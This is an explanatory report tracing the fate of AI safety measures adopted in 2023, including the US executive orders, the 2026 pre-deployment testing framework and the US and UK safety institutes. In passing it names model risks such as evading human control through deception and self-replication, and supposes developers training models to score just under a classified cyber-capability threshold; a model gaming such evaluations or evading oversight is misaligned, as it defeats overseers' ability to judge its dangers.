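# What became of the AI safety policies adopted in 2023

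## What was adopted in 2023 and how survival is judged

AI safety policy covers the laws, government bodies, international pledges and company rules meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Very little of it dealt with large general-purpose systems before 30 November 2022, when the AI company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. By the end of 2023, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, the United States and the United Kingdom had each founded an institute to test AI models, fifteen companies had made safety promises to the White House, and negotiators in Brussels had settled the terms of a European AI law. These thirteen months are the surprise window, when measures that had found few sponsors a year earlier became politically possible because of sudden public attention.

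A new US president has since revoked the order, both institutes have changed their names, and some of the companies have rewritten their policies. A measure was durable if it stayed in force and kept doing what it was adopted to do. Whether the 2023 measures were durable depends a good deal on which ones are counted and what qualifies as survival.

### How AI risk reached the political agenda

ChatGPT spread faster than any consumer product analysts had seen before. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), a note from a Washington think tank, gives 57 million users by the end of December 2022. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported for Reuters that analysts at the bank UBS estimated 100 million monthly users in January, a number TikTok took about nine months to reach and Instagram two and a half years. These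 are outside estimates and the exact month is uncertain, but the scale is not in much doubt. An audience that large must have included a fair number of legislators and their staff.

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The most widely repeated claim from the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-4*, was that the model passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10 percent. GPT-4's reported percentile was too high. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* found a percentile near 90 only by comparing the model with February test takers, many of whom were retaking an exam they had failed the previous July. Compared with first-time takers, GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile overall and about the 42nd on the essays. GPT-3.5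 scored near the 2nd percentile on the same measure, so the progress the public was reacting to in spring 2023 was real, even though the reported figure was inflated.

Two open letters then drew attention to the dangers of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, organised *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter's signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Elon Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March in its notice *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures.

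No leading laboratory announced such a pause. The less quoted part of the letter, a list of things governments ought to build, came closer to what followed. The signatories wanted:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks to tell synthetic content from real
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm
- public money for technical safety research

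Four months after the letter, the companies' promises to the White House included watermarking and outside testing, and the October executive order included reporting on very large training runs. This overlap does not show that the letter caused these policies, since researchers had proposed most of them before 2023 and officials had other advisers.

The second letter was one sentence long. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, quotes it as saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The letter contained no policy, so chief executives could sign it without halting any work. Those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers, signed alongside Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner,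 but Meta's leaders did not. In the New York Times, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

Some readers suspected that the warning was advertising. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) went on to ask whether it was a marketing ploy. That suspicion is reasonable for executives, because warning that a product may become dangerously powerful also makes it sound impressive, but it is much less plausible for the academics on the list.

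By then the White House was already talking to the companies. President Biden and the vice president met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, and Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco in June, according to the White House fact sheet of 21 July, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The first commitments came about seven weeks after the extinction statement. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas had warned almost two years before ChatGPT that the window of opportunity in AI policy was closing, though the shocks they had in mind were scandals over biased algorithms.

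### The measures in order of date

All dates are in 2023.

- **21 July:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make eight voluntary commitments to the White House.
- **12 September:** Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability make commitments of their own in a second round.
- **19 September:** Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier safety policy, that is, a company's statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
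- **30 October:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- **30 October:** The G7 governments publish guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the product of their Hiroshima Process.
- **1 November:** Governments at the UK's summit at Bletchley Park, China's and the United States' among them, issue a joint declaration on AI risk.
- **1 November:** The US government announces its AI Safety Institute.
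- **2 November:** The UK government launches its own AI Safety Institute.
- **8 December:** Negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states reach political agreement on the AI Act.
- **18 December:** OpenAI publishes a first version of its Preparedness Framework, its own frontier safety policy.

The entries are less independent of one another than they look in a list. The White House's fact sheet for the second round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described the promises as "an important bridge to government action". It announced that an executive order was in preparation and presented the commitments as a complement to the G7 process and the British summit. Officials had also consulted twenty other countries, including the UK and Japan. A few dozen officials and a handful of companies helped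 produce most of the entries. If several entries later ended at the same time, one election might explain all of them, and counting each as a separate failure would overstate the evidence.

### Which measures count

A measure counts as a case if a government or company adopted it, or added its decisive content, during the surprise window. It must also be a safety measure, meaning one intended to find or limit the dangers of advanced AI. This requirement excludes several things the White House listed beside the commitments, such as $140 million for seven new AI research institutes and a two-year contest to protect important software with AI. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is excluded because the White House published it in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

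The EU AI Act counts as a 2023 policy only under the clause about decisive content, because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Its drafters were then thinking mainly of AI built for particular uses, such as sorting job applications. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, the act's term for models that can serve many different tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT. The member states' position of December 2022 had some provisions on general-purpose systems, but these were drafted before ChatGPT appeared and left most of the detail to the Commission. Parliament and the member states negotiated the chapter that became law during 2023. This report therefore treats that chapter as a case, but not the older parts of the act.

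The second hard case is the reverse of the first. On 26 January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, released a voluntary guide to help organisations find and reduce the risks of the AI systems they build or use. The guide, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), sorts this work under four headings: govern (set up responsibility inside the organisation), map (work out where a system could do harm), measure and manage. Observers at the time treated it as part of the same run of events. For example, EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from a US privacy group, placed the July commitments "six months after" it.

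The NIST framework dates from 2023, but its origin is earlier. Congress ordered it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST spent eighteen months on it, starting in mid-2021, working with more than 240 organisations and taking public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. Surprise at ChatGPT can therefore have had very little to do with it. The framework serves here as a comparison because it was a voluntary AI measure from the same period, issued by the agency that would later house the US institute, but was developed slowly and methodically.

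The later history of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is only one document, does not clearly support the idea that policies developed slowly are more likely to last. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and the agency was still revising the text in August 2026. NIST never withdrew the framework, though, and added a companion document on generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure in April 2026. Executive Order 14110 had asked for the generative AI companion, so part of the framework's growth came from a policy adopted in 2023.

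### Who can undo what

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. The president can use only powers already given by the Constitution or a statute, and the order applies to private companies only where an agency has legal authority over them. A later president can revoke it without a vote in Congress, as President Trump did with Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Congress can also override an order by passing a law, and courts can block one. After an order is revoked, guidance that agencies issued under it stays published and staff stay employed until someone decides otherwise.

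A statute is a law passed by a legislature. In the United States, both chambers of Congress must pass it and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Repeal requires the same steps, so a statute usually outlasts the government that made it. Passing or amending an EU regulation such as the AI Act likewise requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Courts can strike down a statute, and a government that opposes it can weaken it by withholding staff or enforcing it late.

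A president can change the terms agencies use but not the wording of a statute, which only Congress can amend. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes a 2026 executive order that directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. Even a policy required by statute may have little protection, however. Congress required the NIST framework but left the drafting to the agency, so a White House plan was enough to reopen the text.

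The July commitments were public promises that any of the companies could drop without asking anyone. A note by the law firm Jones Day, *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), described them as non-binding. US consumer law does forbid companies to deceive the public, so a firm that advertises a safety practice it has abandoned takes some legal risk. A new president cannot revoke a company's promise but can stop asking about it. Companies' own safety policies are also voluntary, and management or the board can rewrite them. The Bletchley declaration for governments and the G7 code for developers are non-binding too.

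None of this determines how long a measure will last. A president may leave a predecessor's order in place for decades, and a company may keep a promise because customers or employees expect it to.

### Formal status and function

Each measure gets two codes. Formal status records whether the text or body is in force, renamed, amended, never completed or revoked. Function records what happens in practice, such as whether anyone still tests models, files reports or publishes results.

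One code is not enough, because a policy's formal status and its function can change independently. Suppose, as an invented example, that a president orders AI developers to send their safety tests to a new registry, where twelve officials read them. If a successor revokes the order, but the trade ministry puts the same duty into its purchasing contracts and the same officials keep reading the reports, the policy's function continues despite the revocation. If the successor instead keeps the order but moves the officials to other work, the order remains in force even though nobody reads the reports.

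Dilution and revival fall between survival and loss. A measure is diluted when it stays in force but requires less, covers less or is enforced more weakly than at the start. A function is revived when it is revoked or lapses and then returns under another instrument or name.

Whether an institution keeps or changes its name is a poor guide to whether its work has continued. The US AI Safety Institute has had two new names since 2023, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 24 November 2026 it was asking for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. The "SI" in that title is the new house style and is no evidence that the staff had changed their subject. The draft by itself also doesn't show that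 they were still testing models before release.

Function is the harder code to assign, because the evidence that a company had outsiders test a model may be the company's own word, whereas anyone can look up whether an order is in force. Companies might also have acted the same way without the measure. At the launch of GPT-4, four months before it promised the White House external testing, OpenAI reported that it had engaged more than 50 experts to probe the model for dangerous behaviour. Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* summarises a review after one year, which found more testing and watermarking but could not determine whether the companies would have done these things without the commitments. A function coded as continuing has therefore survived, whether or not the measure is the reason.

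Survival is judged at two dates, the end of 2025 and December 2026. The first is two years after the window closed and almost a year into a new US administration, long enough for a hostile government to have revoked what it could revoke quickly. The second allows for slower changes, including the return of functions that would have been counted as lost at the end of 2025. A count made only in December 2026 would miss the period when those functions were absent, during which developers kept releasing new models.

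## The US executive order on AI: carried out, revoked, partly brought back

Executive Order 14110 was the broadest measure of 2023. It fills 36 pages in the Federal Register (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023) and sets out eight guiding principles, which cover workers, civil rights, privacy and competition as well as safety. The parts most relevant to this report are President Biden's instructions on very large training runs, cloud computing, testing guidance, synthetic DNA and the government's own use of AI. These instructions fared very differently from one another, both before and after President Trump revoked the order.

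Researchers at Stanford University, who built a public tracker for the order, counted 150 separate requirements in it. On its first anniversary, the White House announced that agencies had completed on time every task due by then, more than a hundred in all. That is the administration's own count, and it is generous, because where Biden had told the Commerce Department to propose a rule, publishing the proposal completed the task even if no rule followed. Two of the provisions that most directly concerned AI developers got no further than a proposed rule.

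### The duty to report large training runs

Section 4.2 came closest to regulating the companies that build advanced AI. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require them to report to the government if they were developing, or planned to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the finished product included safeguards.

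Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will be able to do such things, so the order relied on the amount of computation used in training instead. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

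By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). A model with one trillion parameters therefore reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

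Companies above the threshold had to describe their ongoing and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who held the model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy, and how they protected those weights. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters separately had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

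Biden based all this on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It also lets the government demand information from companies. A company that wilfully refuses can be fined, and its officers can be imprisoned. The order did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model.

The secretary's deadline fell on 28 January 2024, and the White House announced the next day that Commerce had used the act to compel reports directly from developers of the most powerful systems. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a standing rule that would require quarterly reports, and estimated that no more than fifteen companies would exceed its thresholds. The bureau never finalized the rule. Anything the companies sent stayed confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much officials learned from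 it.

### When a model first passed 10^26 operations

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023. Biden's threshold was thus above every known model on the day he signed. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first known model to exceed it was Grok 3, with several times 10^26 operations. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, four weeks after the revocation.

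But xAI trained Grok 3 well before releasing it, on a cluster in Memphis that began with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision usual in training, so together they can perform about 10^20, roughly the order's threshold for clusters. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of the theoretical maximum. At that rate, the cluster would need about 29 days to reach the order's training threshold of 10^26 operations. Musk said in early January 2025 that the main phase of Grok 3's training was complete, so the run almost certainly passed that threshold while Biden was still president.

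No known model trained with more than 10^26 operations had been released by 20 January 2025, but at least one had very probably passed that point in training. These figures are estimates, because developers rarely publish their own, but an error of a factor of two would not change the result for Grok 3. The duty covered ongoing and planned work, so it had work to apply to in its last months. It lapsed a week before its first anniversary, just as models of the size it was meant for began to appear, though the threshold survived in state law.

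### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

US export controls restrict which advanced chips foreign buyers can get, but a foreign developer may be able to rent the same chips over the internet. Biden told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The interim threshold was 10^26 operations for training, on a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. American companies would also have had to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities, means of payment and internet addresses.

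Commerce published a proposed rule on 29 January 2024 and took comments until the end of April. No final rule followed. The change of president does not fully explain this, because part of the rule had an older basis. The checks on the identity of foreign cloud customers go back to Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. Biden's Commerce Department took three years to propose them. Trump did not revoke Order 13984 in January 2025, so the identity checks kept a basis in presidential policy while the reports on training runs lost theirs. Neither became a binding rule, even though both presidents had supported the identity checks.

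### Guidance, boards, DNA and shared computing

Agencies did much more to carry out the instructions that required only their own work. NIST had 270 days to write guidance, and on the final day, 26 July 2024, it published a companion to its risk framework on generative AI and a second companion on secure software development. That day the US institute also released a first draft of guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use models. It released a second draft in January 2025, days before the inauguration. The finished documents stayed available after the revocation.

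Biden planned two stages for critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. Agencies would first assess the risks and write guidelines, and the White House would then coordinate steps to make all or suitable parts of the guidelines mandatory. The Treasury published its report on AI and cybersecurity in banking in March 2024, and the Department of Homeland Security issued its guidelines in April. The timetable then allowed 240 days, until about Christmas, to move towards mandates. The department's main publication in that period was another voluntary framework, released in November. Homeland Security had also set up an advisory AI Safety and Security Board, with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft among its members. In the first days of the new administration, the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees.

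The 2023 order also tied federal research funding to the screening of synthetic DNA purchases. Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialised manufacturers, which can check the customer and compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from manufacturers that screen, starting in the spring of 2025. In May 2025 Trump signed an order on biological research that gave the office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The office missed that deadline, even though the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed mandatory screening for institutions with federal funding. The requirement was still under revision at the end of 2025.

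The part of the order that met the least disruption was the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power, data and models they could not otherwise afford. The National Science Foundation launched it on 24 January 2024 with ten other agencies and about two dozen companies and non-profits as partners. It continued under Trump, whose Action Plan supported making it more permanent. The idea came from a 2020 law and a task force that did most of its work before ChatGPT. The pilot is also only loosely a safety measure, since universities can use it for any kind of AI research. Its survival is therefore little evidence of how well safety policy lasts.

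### How Trump revoked the order and what he reissued

Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office through Order 14148, which lists 78 revocations (Federal Register, 2025). The AI order is entry (ggg), between one on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In the opening paragraphs of Order 14148, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but does not mention AI.

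The AI order would probably have been revoked even if Trump had left most of Biden's other orders alone. The Republican platform of July 2024 had named it and promised to repeal it, describing it as an obstacle to innovation that imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Trump had campaigned on that promise.

Order 14148 also directed two White House councils to review all actions taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. Three days later Trump signed Order 14179, which gave the AI part of that work to his science adviser, his special adviser on AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. According to the text in the Federal Register (2025), they were to immediately review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under Order 14110. Order 14179 also called for the action plan that came out in July 2025.

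The review's clearest product was a new pair of memoranda on the government's own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, had issued its first memorandum under Biden's order in March 2024. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, publish an inventory of its AI systems, and apply minimum safeguards to systems that could affect people's safety or rights. If a system lacked these safeguards by 1 December 2024, the agency had to stop using it or obtain an extension or waiver. A second memorandum that autumn covered buying AI.

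Order 14179 gave Trump's budget office 60 days to revise both 2024 memoranda, and the replacements came out on 3 April 2025, about ten days late. They kept the chief AI officers, the inventories, the impact assessments and the testing before use, but were weaker overall. They merged Biden's two categories, safety-impacting and rights-impacting, into a single category of "high-impact" AI, gave agencies another year to comply, and dropped much of the language on equity.

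The guidance probably survived in part because the AI in Government Act of 2020 already required it, so a president who dropped it would have left a statutory task undone. It also helped that the memoranda governed civil servants, not companies, so the complaint about hindering private innovation hardly applied to them.

### The arguments for revoking and for amending

Critics who wanted the order revoked argued that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for war and emergencies, and that using it to require routine reports from software companies stretched it beyond its purpose. House Republicans held a hearing in March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI". Critics also argued that reports and tests would slow American developers in their competition with China. Trump repeated this second argument in the opening of Order 14409 in 2026, where he credited his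 administration with removing "bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers.

The legal argument was serious, and no court ever settled it. The economic argument was weaker, at least for the safety provisions. The reporting duty applied to a few of the world's richest companies, covered mostly information they already had, and, as written, did not delay any release. Critics could answer that reporting is often a first step towards licensing, and that a president who stretches one statute to collect information may stretch another to impose conditions. In the order, Biden did envisage moving from guidance to mandates, at least for infrastructure.

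Others criticised particular provisions and wanted to improve them. Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that fixed compute thresholds would become outdated, because smaller models keep catching up with larger ones and the link between computing power and danger is uncertain. She favoured a wider set of risk measures and thresholds that change as the field does. Much of this could be done without a new order, since Biden had told the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly.

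Trump could also have amended Order 14110, dropping the equity provisions and keeping the reports on training runs. In June 2025 he did amend a cybersecurity order that Biden had signed in his last week in office, cutting some provisions and keeping others. The argument for amending Order 14110 was that the government would otherwise lose its only compulsory source of information on the largest training runs just as they were growing.

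Ben Buchanan, who helped write the companies' 2023 pledges, told David Sanger of the New York Times, "We recognised in 2023 that voluntary pledges alone would not be enough" (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). He said this was why the order followed them. Buchanan has an interest in defending his own work and has consulted for Anthropic, but the sequence of events supports his account.

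### Order 14409

For more than sixteen months after the revocation, no presidential order provided for government testing of advanced models before release. The administration changed its policy after Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, in the spring of 2026. Trump signed Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called it the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation". That description fits White House policy, although NIST already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models.

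The order is a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a client note from a Washington lobbying firm. He rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Trump said he delayed the order because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model, according to *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026), but that figure deserves some caution because the article's publisher, Your AI Reference, is a minor news site.

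The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), is three pages long, and only Section 3 resembles Biden's order. That section gives several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, decides which models have reached that level after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and others.

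The same agencies were to design a framework with three voluntary steps. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The two sides can then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early to strengthen their defences.

In the text, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release of the model "to other trusted partners", though many accounts describe them as a period before public release. Partners may get the model well before the public does, so the government could see it earlier than those accounts suggest. But 30 days is the maximum, and there is no minimum.

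Much of the rest of the order concerns defending government networks, where Trump's instructions resemble some of Biden's. In 2023 Biden ordered the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to run pilot projects in which AI models would help find and repair flaws in government software. In 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to find such flaws and coordinate repairs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that certain tasks in the two orders are similar, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

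### The two orders side by side

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Position of companies | Duty to report | Invitation to take part |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training (10^23 for mainly biological data) | Result on a classified test of cyber capability |
| Who sets the trigger | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other departments | NSA director, after consulting other officials |
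| What the government gets | Written information, including the company's own test results | Access to the model |
| When | From the planning of a training run onwards | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Dangers named | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Large computing clusters | Owners report location and capacity | No provision |
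| Foreign cloud customers | Commerce to propose rules | No provision |
| Licence to release a model | No provision | Section 3 authorises none |

The obvious loss is that developers' participation is now voluntary instead of mandatory. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline, the criteria may be too narrow, or the time may be too short to find the risks. The narrower range of dangers matters at least as much. Software exploitation was only one of Biden's three examples of a serious risk. Under Order 14409, a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

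In other respects the newer order is better designed. A compute threshold is easy to apply, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do and misses small models with dangerous skills. A capability test measures what officials are worried about. Access to the model also lets government testers examine it themselves, whereas Biden's reporting duty left them relying on the company's account. However, a capability trigger comes later than a compute threshold, because developers know the size of a training run before it starts but can't test a model until it exists.

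The classified test also makes it harder to check which models are covered. Anyone with an estimate of a model's training compute could check whether the duty in Biden's order applied to it, whereas only the NSA and those it chooses to tell can know whether Trump's order covers a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already hold contracts with the Defense Department and take no money from the developers. Government officials would still make the final decision.

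The White House presented the orders as different in attitude, contrasting Biden's top-down approach with Trump's work "hand-in-hand with American industry" (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the AI caucus in Congress, objected that companies remained free to release powerful models.

It is harder to say how voluntary the new arrangement is in practice. By its own terms, Section 3 does not authorize a licensing scheme, but it leaves the government's other powers unchanged. In June 2026 the administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). OpenAI then worked closely with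 the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave officials early access to a cyber model the same month. After seeing Anthropic temporarily lose its products, other companies had good reason to accept an invitation from the government. In that sense Biden's order, though compulsory, was milder, because it contained no means of stopping a release.

### The framework that nobody has published

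A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the agencies had finished the framework on time but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials met Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies to go through it. However, Forlini described the text under review as the "current draft" and wrote that it was unclear whether the work was finished.

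Reports conflict on who had seen the text beforehand. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans who said the leading companies had yet to see any details on the morning of the meeting. Both could be true if the companies saw an early version but not the finished one. Semafor also pointed out that developers who had not been briefed would have to decide whether to join a programme without knowing its terms.

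If the NSA published its test, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and the questions might give attackers ideas. That is a reason to hide the test items and perhaps the exact threshold, but it does not explain why the White House would also withhold the procedure, the eligibility rules for trusted partners or the list of participants. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, wrote on X that "secret, voluntary rules" could not govern such an important technology.

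Five weeks later the White House had still not published the framework or given a date for releasing it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review, or even say whether one had taken place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had written to the White House asking for the framework's release. Most of what the public knew about participation came from the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

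The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency sought access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies that had volunteered to take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework had still not come out by mid-October, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was already calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He said it was unsettled which models the arrangement covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

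By the end of 2025, the compulsory part of Order 14110 was gone. The reporting duty had lapsed, the two proposed rules were unfinished, and nothing had replaced them at federal level. By December 2026 the government had partly revived the order's function. Under a new framework, it could again see some advanced models before release. The framework covers a narrower subject, its terms are secret, and it is formally voluntary. Most of the information needed to judge how well it works is classified or unpublished.

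A reporting duty may yet return. On 4 October 2026 Trump set up a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to make recommendations. Clayton said on 17 October that the group was considering mandatory reporting for AI developers, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He meant reporting of incidents, such as AI agents breaking into websites, not of training runs. When the task force met the signatories of the voluntary White House Accord on 3 December, the milestones they announced concerned auditors, board reviews and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

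## The government AI safety institutes

The US AI Safety Institute stayed open when President Trump revoked Order 14110. The Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST, under authority the agency already had, and Vice President Harris announced it in London on 1 November 2023. The order does not mention an institute, though news reports sometimes credit the order with creating it, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* does so. Because the institute had no formal founding act, a later president had nothing to revoke, but a Commerce secretary could rename it, replace its director or close it without asking Congress.

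The UK institute, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched a day later, had no firmer legal basis. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute requires ministers to keep it. Both governments have since removed "safety" from their institute's name. The UK institute nevertheless grew and kept publishing. The US institute continued to test models, but by November 2026 it had no permanent director and had not published a separate evaluation of an American model for almost two years.

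### Two unequal starts

The UK institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million to spend. The government made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, its chair in June and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. By the Bletchley summit Hogarth had hired researchers from leading laboratories and universities, so Sunak was making an existing team permanent when he launched the institute. The government wanted the institute to test advanced models, do basic safety research and share what it learned, but not to act as a regulator. Its tests were to cover skills useful for weapons or cyberattacks, effects on society, weaknesses in safeguards, and loss of human control.

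The US institute was at first only an announcement. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its first director in February 2024, and Congress provided the first $10 million the following month. Commerce wanted it to develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers a place to study emerging risks and known harms. Kelly's early plans included watermarks to distinguish synthetic content from real, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*.

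### The first access agreements

On 29 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US institute, agreeing to give it access to major new models before and after their public release. The UK institute was already testing some models under the companies' Bletchley pledge, and the two institutes had agreed in April 2024 to work together.

In a typical test, the developer gives the institute a version of the model with some or all of its safeguards removed, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Testers set it tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, and compare its results with those of earlier models. They send their findings to the developer. The developer decides whether to change anything, and neither institute can delay a release.

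The institutes published joint results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 in December, having tested both models before release. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the Claude tests also covered the strength of the model's safeguards. The reports had no results on bias, privacy or jobs.

The US institute was already concentrating on national security under President Biden. In November 2024, six months before it dropped "Safety" from its name, it set up and chaired a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. They were to test models for dangers ranging from nuclear and biological weapons to conventional military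 uses.

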